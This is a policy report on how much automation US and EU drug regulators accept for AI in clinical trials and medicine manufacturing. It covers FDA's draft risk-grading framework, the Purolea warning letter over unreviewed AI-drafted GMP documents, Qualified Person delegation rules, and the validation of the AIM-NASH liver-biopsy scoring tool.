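# Human oversight of AI in clinical trials and medicine manufacturing: how much automation regulators accept

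## Which decisions AI now touches and who regulates them

Human oversight of AI in medicine development means that people check, correct or stop the output of AI models that companies use to test and make medicines. Developers use these models to shape clinical trials, propose doses, score biopsies and scans, inspect filled vials and draft quality records. Some of the output becomes evidence in applications for approval, and some affects whether a batch of finished medicine may leave the factory. The law made particular people or committees responsible for most of these decisions long before companies used AI, and regulators must now decide how much of the work a model can take over.

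How much automation regulators accept depends on the task. For some tasks, they expect case-by-case review, in which a qualified person checks every output before anyone acts on it. For others, they accept review by exception, in which a person checks only the outputs that a system flags as unusual or out of limits, or they rely on tests that the company ran before using the model.

In the United States, one agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), oversees trials, approves medicines and inspects factories. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates many applications for approval, national agencies authorise trials and inspect manufacturers, and the European Commission grants EU-wide approvals and publishes the manufacturing rules. The United Kingdom has its own regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

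### One medicine, from trial plan to batch release

This section uses an imaginary injectable medicine for a chronic liver disease as its example. Many of the AI uses described for it are also examples in FDA's draft guidance for industry, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025).

The sponsor, the company that takes responsibility for a trial, first designs it. Its physicians and statisticians decide who may join, how many people they need and which endpoint to use (the outcome measured to judge whether a treatment works). An AI model can combine patient registries, genetic databases and earlier trials to predict whose disease will progress, and the statisticians may use that prediction to choose a subgroup or argue for a smaller trial. An ethics committee and the regulator then review the plan.

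The next decision is whom to enrol. Traditionally, the investigator, the physician who runs the trial at a given hospital, has decided by comparing each candidate with the criteria in the trial plan. An AI model can search medical records for candidates, or sort participants by risk once they have joined.

Clinical pharmacologists use animal data and earlier trials to choose which doses to study, and the investigator gives those doses within the limits of the trial plan. A model can predict how the body will absorb and clear the drug, and how benefit and toxicity change with the amount in the blood. Software that proposes the next dose for an individual participant is a fairly small extension of such a model.

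Reading biopsies after treatment has been a pathologist's job. In trials that count events such as heart attacks, a committee of physicians rules on the doubtful ones. Software can now score the tissue image or classify the event, and developers can seek formal FDA qualification for AI tools that evaluate patients or adjudicate endpoints.

Once the medicine is on sale, good manufacturing practice (GMP), the binding quality rules for making medicines, governs every batch. Process engineers have set the manufacturing conditions, and trained inspectors or conventional cameras have looked for cracked, dirty or under-filled vials. A model can help select the conditions or examine every vial on the line. Quality staff used to write the record explaining why a batch went outside its limits, and a language model can now draft it. In the US, the manufacturer's quality unit, which must approve or reject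 procedures, materials and products, then decides on the batch. In the EU, a named individual called the Qualified Person certifies each batch before release. FDA notes in the draft guidance that the quality unit remains ultimately responsible for the finished product when a manufacturer uses AI in production.

European drafters call a manufacturing use of AI a "critical GMP application" if it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Fill inspection clearly qualifies. Planning staff training probably doesn't, and drafting quality records falls somewhere in between.

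There is no good public count of how often companies use AI at each of these steps. FDA reported in its Federal Register notice announcing the draft (2025) that it had reviewed over 300 submissions with AI or machine-learning components, across all phases of development. The figure gives only a rough sense of scale, because FDA did not say how many of those submissions relied heavily on a model.

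### Four degrees of automation

At any of these steps a company can give a model more or less room. Four degrees cover most arrangements:

1. The model suggests and a person decides. Nothing happens until the person acts.
2. The model decides unless a person objects. The person sees the output and can stop it, but if the person does nothing the output stands.
3. People see only exceptions. Ordinary outputs take effect without anyone looking at them.
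4. The model acts alone under monitoring. Nobody reviews individual outputs beforehand. People track error rates and changes in the incoming data, and step in when the figures move.

This scale is descriptive and has no legal standing, and FDA's draft has no equivalent. It helps mainly because "human oversight" can refer to any of its four levels.

In the first degree, human-in-the-loop, the model informs a decision that a person makes. This amounts to case-by-case review only if a qualified person checks each output. The third degree, review by exception, also requires choosing how the system picks the exceptions. If it uses the model's own confidence score, a wrong output with a high score never reaches a person.

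An override is a reviewer's rejection or change of a model's output. Override counts are hard to interpret on their own because a reviewer who never overrides may be working with a very good model, or may have stopped checking the outputs. Psychologists call the second possibility automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can leave a company with nominal review, which appears in the records but is unlikely to change a wrong output.

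How much a company can rely on testing also depends on the kind of model. A static model's parameters don't change during use, and a deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. If an inspection model has both properties, the company can test it on a set of vial images in March and expect the same answers to the same images in June. The March results still apply to the model running on the line in June, though they don't guarantee good answers to new images. A language model that samples its wording may answer the same question differently on two runs, and a model that keeps learning in use may no longer match the version the company tested.

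### How FDA grades the risk of a model

In its draft, FDA aims to settle how much evidence a company needs before anyone relies on a model's output. The agency calls this goal credibility, meaning trust in a model's performance for one particular use, based on evidence the company has collected. FDA does not propose to approve models in general. A tool that is credible for sorting patients into research groups may not be credible for choosing their doses.

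The draft does not cover AI used in drug discovery. It also excludes AI used for operational efficiency, such as drafting a regulatory submission, provided that the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A language model that drafts records of production faults in a factory could therefore still be covered, because a badly drafted record could affect drug quality.

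FDA lays out seven steps:

1. Define the question of interest, the specific question or decision that the model addresses.
2. Define the context of use: the part that the model's output will play in answering that question, and how far that part extends. The sponsor states here whether other evidence will stand beside the model.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan to establish credibility. It describes the model, the data behind it, the training, and the tests on data that the developers kept apart from training.
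5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results, along with any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

In the third step, the sponsor assesses model risk by separately rating model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much a decision rests on the model's output rather than on other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the result would be if the answer to the question of interest were wrong, and FDA recommends that sponsors weigh both the severity and the probability of the harm. Model risk rises as either rating rises.

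FDA wants companies to rate the consequence of a wrong decision without considering the model's role in it. Sending the wrong patient home is equally dangerous whether a committee or an algorithm made the choice. A company that redesigns the process around the model can therefore change the influence rating but not the consequence rating.

FDA gives a matrix that runs from low to high but no formula for the ratings, which it leaves to the judgement of subject experts at the company and the agency, so two competent teams could grade the same model differently. The scheme borrows its main concepts from ASME V&V40, an engineering standard for medical devices that was written with physics-based simulations in mind. An engineer can often inspect the equations behind a simulation, but this is rarely possible in the same way for a trained neural network. FDA lists the difficulty of understanding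 how AI models reach their conclusions as a special challenge.

FDA may ask for minimal information about a model graded low-risk, but for everything on its list and more, with stricter performance criteria, if the model is graded high-risk. Oversight should also match the risk. FDA does not prescribe human review of each output at any grade, but where a person is in the loop, it asks the company to test how well the person and the model perform together, not just the model alone.

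If the evidence falls short at step 7, FDA lists five options. The sponsor can reduce the model's influence by adding other kinds of evidence, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the context of use. A human reviewer would presumably count as a control or, depending on what the reviewer knows, as a source of other evidence.

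Manufacturing gets extra attention because a model there may run for years. Incoming data can drift from the training data, for example after a change of supplier, and some models adapt without human intervention. FDA wants manufacturers to monitor performance continually, to plan how often they check it and what triggers a new test, and to manage changes through the same system as the rest of the plant. Manufacturers keep the detailed plan in the plant's quality system and include a summary in the marketing application for any model specific to a product or process.

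### Two worked examples

FDA illustrates the first three steps with two invented drugs.

Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after dosing, though some proved to be at low risk. In a new study the sponsor wants a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send low-risk participants home for outpatient monitoring. The model's output alone would determine who goes home, so FDA rates its influence as high. The consequence of an error is also high, because a participant wrongly classed as low-risk could have the reaction in a place without proper treatment. Together, these two ratings make the model risk high.

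Drug B is an injectable medicine in multidose vials. The manufacturer proposes an AI system that assesses the fill level of every vial from images. Fill volume is a critical quality attribute (a property that must stay within set limits). A wrong fill can lead to medication errors, for instance when staff cannot withdraw the labelled amount, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the fill volume of a representative sample from each batch as part of release testing. Because the model is not the sole basis for release, FDA rates its influence as low, and the model risk is medium.

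The batch sample lowers the grade only by lowering the influence rating, since an under-filled vial is just as harmful with or without it. Without the sample, Drug B would presumably get the same grade as Drug A, though FDA does not work through that case. The sponsor of Drug A could try to lower its grade by adding a check, such as requiring a normal blood test several hours after dosing before anyone goes home, assuming that such a test could detect the reaction early.

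Whether a physician's signature would have the same effect seems to depend on what evidence the physician adds, because FDA defines a model's influence as the contribution of its evidence relative to other evidence. A physician who examines the participant and reads the chart adds some evidence, but one who only sees the model's risk score and signs adds almost none, even though the file would show a human decision. FDA does not discuss this case.

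The check in the Drug B example measures a sample of vials independently of the model, so it is not a review of the model's output either. The model's answer cannot sway the measurement, as it might sway a reviewer, but sampling catches large, systematic failures much more reliably than rare ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a batch holds 10,000 vials and the manufacturer measures 50. If a blocked nozzle under-fills one vial in ten and the model misses all of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. If the model misses ten bad vials scattered through the whole batch, the chance is about 5%. A "medium" grade does not distinguish between these two kinds of failure, and FDA gives no sample size for its example.

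### What binds and what advises

The binding rules mostly predate the AI boom. In the US, they include the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and the regulations under it, which set out the duties of the quality unit and the protections for trial participants. FDA's guidance is not binding, even in final form. The word "should" in guidance marks a recommendation, and a company may take another approach if it satisfies the law. In practice, a company that departs from guidance has to persuade reviewers who tend to follow it, so even a draft is worth reading closely.

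EMA's September 2024 reflection paper on AI across the life cycle of a medicine is also advisory. It sets out what the agency expects developers to consider, including for models used in clinical trials. The agency expects more scrutiny where a model could harm patients or influence a regulatory decision.

On 14 January 2026, FDA and EMA jointly announced ten guiding principles for using AI to generate evidence across a medicine's life cycle (FDA, 2026). Under the principles, which EIN Presswire reprinted, AI should be human-centric by design, and developers should match their approach to the risk, follow relevant standards, state the context of use clearly and draw on several disciplines. They should also govern and document their data, follow good practice when designing and building models, test performance in proportion to risk, manage each model over its whole life, and provide clear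 information on the essentials. Several of these principles restate ideas from FDA's draft. "Human-centric by design" is the closest to oversight, but its heading alone is compatible with any of the four degrees of automation. The law firm Jones Day, in *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026), describes the principles as voluntary and as groundwork for later guidance.

Draft Annex 22 would add a chapter on AI to the EU's GMP guide, which inspectors use to judge manufacturers. It would limit AI in critical GMP applications to static, deterministic models. Manufacturers have no duty to follow it until the Commission publishes a final version and that version takes effect.

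| Document | Standing in late 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US statute and GMP regulations | In effect | Binding |
| FDA draft guidance, January 2025 | Draft, with no sign of a final version | Advice, and still advice if final |
| EMA reflection paper, September 2024 | Adopted | Advice |
| EMA-FDA principles, January 2026 | Published | Voluntary |
| EU GMP Annex 22 | Draft | None yet; part of the EU GMP guide once in effect |

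### Where the drafts stood in late 2026

FDA asked for comments on its draft guidance by 7 April 2025 so that it could consider them before starting work on the final version. There is no sign that FDA had published a final version by the end of November 2026, but this is weaker evidence than an FDA statement that the draft is still open.

Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that by July 2026 FDA commissioner Marty Makary had stepped down, and Jeremy Walsh, the chief AI officer, and Sridhar Mantha, the acting chief information officer, had also left. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said that AI remained a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, the contact for FDA's drug centre in the January 2025 draft, told Bilodeau that the leadership and governance of agency-wide AI efforts had become unclear.

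It is unclear how the departures affected the guidance. A delay is plausible, but nobody has shown one. Much of the programme that Makary championed concerned FDA's own use of AI, such as Elsa, a language model that helps staff write and summarise reports. The drug centre prepared the guidance for industry with other parts of the agency, and that work could continue under new leadership.

Europe has a fuller timetable. According to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting of its data steering group with the national agencies, a workshop on Annex 22 was planned for July and publication for early 2027. A mature draft of an annex on computerised systems in clinical trials was due in late 2026, a workshop on AI in clinical development in early 2027, and a public consultation on AI in pharmacovigilance (the monitoring of side effects after approval) in the second quarter of 2027. EMA had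 surveyed regulators and companies about what the pharmacovigilance guidance should cover, and human oversight ranked first in the early results. The Commission's proposed Biotech Act, then still under negotiation, would add an article on AI in clinical trials and require EMA to write guidance for the whole life cycle of a medicine. The UK's MHRA was at an earlier stage, having launched a call for evidence on AI in medicines safety and development, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

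Companies that sell the same medicine in many countries would prefer one set of rules. In March 2026 an industry group called for early global alignment on AI in manufacturing, according to *Industry Wants Global Alignment On AI-Related Manufacturing Regulation* (Mishra, 2026). EMA and FDA were working on a shared glossary of about 50 AI terms, which they expected to publish in the last quarter of the year. A broader agreement would most naturally come through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and industry agree common technical guidelines for medicines. At the June meeting, EMA and the national agencies noted that proposals for an ICH guideline on AI were emerging, but they gave priority to European guidance.

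The ICH Assembly met in Prague on 17 and 18 November 2026. It adopted a guideline on stability testing, as GMP Publishing reported, and admitted Hong Kong as a regulatory member, as the Hong Kong government announced in *HK joins int'l drug standards body* (2026). Neither account mentions AI, but both are short, and GMP Publishing presents the stability guideline as one outcome among others, so the Assembly may have taken up an AI topic that neither covered. Even if it did, ICH usually takes several years to turn an accepted topic into a final guideline.

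## The view that a named person must clear every output

Because the law makes people responsible for decisions about medicine quality, some regulators conclude that a qualified person must clear every AI output before anyone acts on it, no matter how well the model has done in tests.

*FDA official offers tips on leveraging AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Tina Kiang, who heads the division for regulations and guidance in FDA's Office of Pharmaceutical Quality, told a biotechnology conference in January 2026 that AI is very intelligent software but still software, and that people make the decisions. From that premise, the argument is roughly that the law assigns a decision to a person or a unit, and if they neglect that duty, regulators can inspect the work, warn the company or take it to court. A model cannot hold a duty, and nobody can usefully penalise it for a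 breach. Its output therefore has no standing until the person with the duty adopts it, and nobody can responsibly adopt something they have not checked.

US rules assign approval to a company's quality control unit rather than to an individual. Under paragraph (c) of eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit*, the unit must approve every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* also requires it to review and approve all production and control records. The rules make no exception for how a document was written, so a specification drafted by a language model needs the same approval as one drafted by a chemist. The company sets out the unit's responsibilities in writing.

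### Purolea Cosmetics Lab

In April 2026, FDA applied these rules in a warning letter to a company that had let AI write its manufacturing documents. According to BioSpace, the letter appears to be the agency's first to deal explicitly with AI in medicine manufacturing.

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, of Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic products, including two labelled for shingles and genital herpes. FDA investigators inspected the plant from 28 to 30 October 2025. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) records that the firm told the investigators it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. It had used AI to create its product specifications, its procedures and its master production or control records, which tell staff how to make each batch and what to check.

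The investigators saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter in several areas. Opening the loading bay door exposed manufacturing directly to the outdoors. The firm had released finished products without testing them for microbes. It had not adequately tested its ingredients for identity, purity or strength, including some at high risk of a contaminant that FDA links to fatal poisonings (the public version of the letter omits the name). The quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release. FDA also classed the shingles and herpes products as unapproved new drugs.

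The exchange that drew the most attention was about process validation, in which a manufacturer shows that its process reliably yields a product of the required quality. Purolea had distributed its products without validating its process. When the investigators pointed this out, the firm replied that it had not known validation was legally required because the requirement never appeared in the AI agent's output.

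FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c) for the failure to review the AI-generated documents. For the missing validation, it cited 21 CFR 211.100, which covers written procedures for production and process control. Purolea had already stopped making drugs. FDA wrote that if the company starts again and uses AI for GMP work, any output or recommendation from an AI agent must be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of the quality unit. The agency based this condition on the two regulations and on section 501(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, under which a drug is adulterated if its maker's methods or controls fall short of GMP.

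In *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis tells companies that they remain fully responsible for AI-generated work, including its omissions. DLA Piper, another law firm, makes a slightly weaker claim in *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), saying that a company cannot entirely delegate compliance to AI tools. ISPE, an engineering society for the pharmaceutical industry, takes the letter to show that a gap in an AI tool's knowledge is no defence.

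The case is fairly weak evidence for reviewing every output, though. FDA faulted the firm for not reviewing its documents and described no particular mistake in them. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer at Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, went further and called the documents completely inaccurate in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026). She did not think FDA objected to AI drafting as such. In her reading, nobody had reviewed the drafts, and nobody at the firm knew enough about GMP to notice the AI's errors.

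If she is right, a signature would not have helped much. The AI had left out a requirement, and a line-by-line reviewer will notice an omission only if they already know what belongs there. The case shows the need for people who understand GMP at least as clearly as the need for a review step. Some of the failures, such as the insects and the loading-bay door, had no obvious link to software. James Boiani, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, told BioSpace that he considered the case a traditional enforcement action over missing oversight, except that the firm had replaced people with software.

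### From one firm to every output

FDA addressed its condition to Purolea alone, and a warning letter to one company does not bind others. Michael Davis, then acting director of FDA's drug centre, soon stated the condition in general terms. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes him from the trade publication Inside Health Policy. Davis said that AI can be a legitimate aid, but that an expert from the quality unit must review, clear and authorise any output before anyone acts on it. He said FDA would treat the use of AI as a substitute for human expert judgment as a GMP violation. Davis had become acting director in May, and RAPS (2026) reported that FDA had made him permanent director by 9 September, so his statement carries some weight as a guide to enforcement.

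Davis asked for an "expert", whereas the letter asked only for an authorised representative. That is a sensible addition after Purolea. He also made no exception for low-risk uses or well-tested tools. Read literally, his statement requires individual review of every output a model produces in a plant.

That reading is hard to reconcile with FDA's draft guidance, which does not call for human review of each output. If "any output" covered each fill-level assessment in the Drug B example, a person would have to look at every vial image, and the system would save very little work. Davis and the letter both referred to AI agents, without defining them, and to help with creating documents, so "any output" probably meant documents and recommendations.

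Kiang's version in January was also looser. As Eglovitch reported it, the quality unit controls how the manufacturer uses AI and its output. A quality unit could do this by approving the procedure for acting on a model's output, without seeing each output. Davis's wording does not seem to allow this. FDA has not publicly reconciled the two versions.

Companies had asked for clearer rules before the Purolea letter appeared. *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity on its approach* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported on a December conference where Tala Fakhouri, by then at the consultancy Parexel, said that AI used to run a trial or make a drug may never appear in an application, yet inspectors can still examine it. She wanted more guidance on this grey area. After the Purolea letter, Vernessa Pollard of DLA Piper told BioSpace that she expected guidance on AI in GMP within one to two years.

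### What a Qualified Person may take on trust

EU law makes an individual responsible for certifying each batch of medicine but lets that person rely on a great deal of other people's work. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the part of the EU GMP guide that covers batch release, sets out the details. The Qualified Person who certifies a batch is responsible for ensuring that it complies with the law, GMP and the medicine's marketing authorisation. The same principles apply to medicines made for trials.

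Before certifying, the Qualified Person must personally ensure only that the manufacturing licence permits the certification, that the company meets any additional national requirements, and that the certification is recorded in a register or equivalent document.

A further 21 points are also the Qualified Person's responsibility, but trained staff or third parties may do the work. The list covers most of what a layperson would think of as checking a medicine:

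- the records are complete, and the right people have endorsed them
- the manufacturing and testing processes remain validated
- the test results for the finished product meet the specification
- investigations into the batch have gone far enough to support certification
- someone has audited the sites that make and test the medicine and its active substance

The Commission accepts that the Qualified Person will need to rely on the company's quality system, and asks for "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". The Qualified Person for the imaginary liver medicine would not look at 10,000 vials or repeat the laboratory tests.

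The Qualified Person may rely on other people's work only under certain conditions, which are stricter where the Qualified Person is further from that work. If an outside auditor inspects a supplier, the Qualified Person should make sure that someone has assessed and approved the report in writing, and should know the outcome of any audit with a critical impact on quality before certifying the batch. A medicine importer may use samples taken at the foreign plant, but it needs a study showing that they represent the imported batch. It must also, at random intervals, test samples taken after import to justify its continued use of the foreign samples.

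In Europe, a named person is responsible for every batch without rechecking every result. Annex 16 does not discuss AI. It allows delegation to trained personnel and third parties, and a model is neither, though a company could argue that a validated model is part of the quality system the Qualified Person relies on. The import rule is perhaps the closest precedent for relying on a model, since it combines a study beforehand with random checks afterwards.

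International rules for trials have a similar structure. ICH E6(R3), the guideline on good clinical practice that ICH adopted in January 2025, allows a sponsor to transfer trial activities to a service provider, but the sponsor keeps ultimate responsibility for them. An investigator may also delegate tasks, but must supervise them in proportion to the importance of the data and the risk to participants. Neither rule requires anyone to redo all the delegated work. A qualified physician remains responsible for medical decisions in the trial. If software proposes the wrong next dose of the liver medicine, the physician cannot use that as an excuse, and the sponsor cannot pass its own responsibility to the vendor.

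### How much review is enough

"Reviewed and cleared" could mean that someone spent an afternoon checking a specification against its sources, or that they glanced at it and clicked a button. In the National Law Review article, the law firm Epstein Becker Green asks how much review FDA requires. It suggests a possible standard under which a company could do less review as it shows that the tool is reliable. The firm argues that without clarity from FDA, quality staff have little reason to cut back on review, because FDA could hold them responsible for any errors they miss.

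The volume of output makes this a practical problem. Suppose an agent monitoring equipment in a plant issues 500 recommendations in an eight-hour shift. A single reviewer who did nothing else would have less than 58 seconds for each. The company could hire more reviewers, have the agent issue fewer recommendations, or accept review in name only. A literal rule that a named person must clear every output would not prevent review in name only, because the record would still show that every recommendation was cleared.

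The quality unit has to approve every procedure that affects quality, however reliable the tool that drafted it. But 211.22 does not specify how long approval should take or what the reviewer should compare the document with, which leaves some room to vary the depth of review. Quality staff presumably read a draft from an experienced colleague less suspiciously than one from a new hire, and they could treat drafts from a well-tested tool like those from the experienced colleague.

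GMP already allows this sort of earned trust for ingredients. A US manufacturer may accept much of a supplier's test report if it runs its own identity test and confirms at suitable intervals that the supplier's results are reliable. FDA cited Purolea for relying on suppliers' certificates without confirming their reliability. FDA has not offered a comparable rule for AI drafts, but one would let a company review a sample in depth and the rest more lightly, as long as the sample had no errors. The analogy is imperfect because a supplier runs the same few tests on each delivery, while a language model may write a hundred good documents of one kind and then get another kind wrong.

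FDA could also assess tools itself. The National Law Review article describes direct regulation of GMP software as unlikely and a voluntary programme as more plausible, perhaps modelled on how FDA qualifies drug development tools. Each plant would then have less to prove on its own. A quality unit would still have to approve its own documents unless FDA changed the regulation.

Lawyers advise companies to keep evidence of real review. An article on Mondaq recommends defined sign-off and audit trails that show reviewers finding and fixing gaps in AI-generated content. This is better than a signature alone, but a very good tool leaves little to fix, so a careful reviewer's trail could look much like that of someone who has stopped reading. Reviewers might then make cosmetic edits to prove that they had read the content.

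### Blame without control

The most serious objection to this view comes from outside medicine. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the outcome. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

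One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a control room light showed only that the system had signalled it to close. Operators thought the valve was shut, and they received much of the blame. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the crew mishandled an aircraft they rarely flew by hand at altitude.

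The reviewer with 58 seconds per recommendation is in a similar position. That person did not choose the tool, probably cannot see why it produced a given output, and has no time to look up the evidence. If a bad recommendation gets through, the reviewer will be on record as having cleared it. Requiring a name on every output could make this situation more common, because it lets a company comply with little effort and leaves the reviewer open to blame.

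Purolea is not an example of the danger Elish describes, because FDA addressed its letter to the owner and president, who ran the firm and could have hired someone with GMP training. US law can also hold the people in charge criminally liable. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over a rodent-infested food warehouse, because his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation. He was convicted under the same Act that governs medicines. This kind of liability depends quite closely on how much control a person had. The danger Elish describes is greater inside the company, where managers can discipline a junior reviewer regardless of whether a court would hold the reviewer liable.

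Defenders of accountability can reply that it also changes what companies do before anything goes wrong. A manufacturer that answers for every bad batch has a reason to test its tools, train its reviewers and give them enough time. If it could blame the model instead, it would have less reason to pay for these measures. The pressure can extend to developers. The National Law Review article warns that a manufacturer facing FDA action could sue the developer for overstating what its product can do.

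The reply is sound in principle, but nobody appears to have measured the effect for AI in medicine manufacturing. Purolea had full legal responsibility throughout and apparently did not know what it had to check. Accountability can't do much to improve checks at a firm that doesn't know its duties, at least until it is inspected. Companies with experienced quality staff are a better test, and they are also the most likely to worry about liability. That worry may lead some of them to improve their checks and others just to add signatures.

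Much of the argument for clearing every output combines two claims that need different support. The first is that someone must answer for the result. This is a claim about law and fairness, and it would hold even if reviewers never caught an error. The second is that human review makes results more accurate, which depends on the task and the reviewer and needs evidence about how reviewers perform. Purolea and Annex 16 support the first claim but provide almost no evidence for the second. Annex 16 also shows that the law can require a responsible person without requiring that person to check each result.

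The distinction matters little for documents in practice, because US regulations require the quality unit to approve them whether or not its review improves them. If a language model drafts the record explaining why a batch of the liver medicine went outside its limits, someone in the unit has to read and approve it. For the camera that inspects the vials, by contrast, the unit must approve the inspection procedure, review the batch record and decide on the batch, but 211.22 does not mention individual images. Anyone who wants a person to look at each image needs evidence that the person would catch defects the camera misses.

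## AI scoring of liver biopsies with a pathologist's approval

AIM-NASH is an AI tool that scores liver biopsies in clinical trials of drugs for a fatty liver disease. EMA and FDA have both accepted it for measuring trial endpoints, on condition that a pathologist approves each result. Its developer, the Boston company PathAI, tested it with and without the pathologist, and a regulator has published figures on how much the pathologist's review adds.

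Specialists have since renamed the disease from non-alcoholic steatohepatitis (NASH) to metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), and PathAI now calls the tool AIM-MASH.

Most of the figures come from EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology*, which the agency's human medicines committee adopted in February 2025. Under the opinion, sponsors may use the tool for a stated purpose in any MASH trial that relies on biopsies. EMA described it as the committee's first qualification opinion on an AI-based method.

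### Why the same biopsy gets different scores

In MASH, fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring, which can lead to cirrhosis, liver cancer or death. To measure it in a trial, a pathologist looks at stained slices of liver tissue and grades four features:

- steatosis, the amount of fat, from 0 to 3
- lobular inflammation, from 0 to 3
- ballooning, the swelling of damaged liver cells, from 0 to 2
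- fibrosis, or scarring, from 0 to 4, where 4 means cirrhosis

The first three add up to an activity score between 0 and 8. Many trials admit only patients with a score of at least 4, including at least one point for each of the three, and stage 2 or 3 fibrosis.

Pathologists score a second biopsy after treatment, and the change from the first decides whether the patient counts as a responder. FDA lists two results that can support approval. One is resolution of MASH without worse fibrosis, where resolution means a ballooning score of 0 and an inflammation score of 0 or 1. The other is an improvement of one fibrosis stage without worse MASH. A trial can also aim for both. A one-point difference on one of these scales can turn a non-responder into a responder.

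Pathologists often differ by that much. In a 2020 study by Davison and colleagues that EMA cites, pairs of readers gave the same fibrosis stage only 51% of the time. EMA considered that study close to a worst case, and other groups have reported much better agreement.

Researchers usually report agreement as a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

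A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With the linear weights PathAI used, a one-stage error on the fibrosis scale counts a quarter as much as a four-stage error. This is a reasonable way to describe general agreement, but it gives fairly little weight to the one-point errors that decide endpoints.

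In the studies that EMA compared, kappas between readers ranged from 0.48 to 0.84 for fibrosis and from 0.33 to 0.46 for lobular inflammation. Individual readers are also inconsistent. When Davison's readers scored the same slides twice, the kappa between their first and second scores for lobular inflammation was 0.23.

Ballooning is especially hard to judge. PathAI showed three expert liver pathologists the same 160 small image frames, and they found ballooned cells in 44%, 58% and 69% of the frames. The expert with the highest percentage included a group of cells that neither the other two experts nor the model classed as ballooned.

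To reduce the effect of scoring errors, sponsors commonly use a panel in which two pathologists read each biopsy and a third settles disagreements. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether fibrosis improved, this is equivalent to a majority vote of three. If each reader were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). Pathologists learn from the same textbooks and share some errors, so the true gain is probably smaller. Panels also take a lot of expert time.

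### From slide to signed score

A laboratory stains one slice of the biopsy to show fat, inflammation and ballooning, and another to show scar tissue. A technician scans both slides at 40x magnification on an Aperio AT2 scanner and uploads the images to PathAI's platform.

One group of neural networks then labels every pixel, marking features such as fat, ballooned cells, scar tissue and flaws in the image. PathAI trained these networks on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists. A second group of networks converts the pattern of labels into the four scores. PathAI trained this second group on scores from ten liver pathologists. Because the pathologists' scores differed, the networks estimated each one's tendency to score high or low, and they leave those tendencies out when scoring new slides. This can't remove a tendency that all ten shared.

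The trial pathologist opens the slides on screen and checks that the tissue, stain and scan are good enough to score. If they aren't, the pathologist can reject the sample or ask for a new stain or scan. The pathologist also looks for signs of other disease and reviews the model's four scores. An optional coloured overlay shows where the model found each feature.

EMA's agreed wording gives the pathologist "an active role" in accepting or rejecting each of the four scores, but in the workflow EMA found acceptable, the pathologist rejects a score only if it differs from their own by two points or more. If the difference is smaller, the pathologist records agreement and the model's score stands. After a rejection, a second pathologist reviews the slide. If the two pathologists can't agree, the first one's score is final.

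The rule is meant to keep one person's habits from bringing back the inconsistency that the tool should remove. But the trial counts a one-stage improvement in fibrosis as success. A pathologist who believes a patient has improved from stage 3 to stage 2 must approve stage 3 if that was the model's score. Ballooning has only three grades, so the pathologist can reject the model's score only when the two scores are at opposite ends of the scale.

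### The validation studies

PathAI ran two main studies with the same reference standard. Two panels of expert liver pathologists, each with two readers and a tiebreaker, scored about half of the biopsies each. PathAI chose the panel members partly for their earlier work for the company. All the validation data came from the United States, and EMA recommended including pathologists from other regions in any further studies.

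The main test was whether the tool agreed with the reference panel about as well as an individual pathologist did without it. PathAI required the tool's kappa to be no more than 0.1 below the pathologists' kappa, even at the unfavourable end of the 95% confidence interval. It defended this margin partly on the grounds that agreement between different pairs of its own experts varied by about as much.

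In the smaller study, the model scored 607 biopsy samples from three trials without a pathologist. It met the margin for all four features. Its kappa was clearly higher than the unaided pathologists' on ballooning (0.60 against 0.43) and slightly lower on steatosis (0.68 against 0.72).

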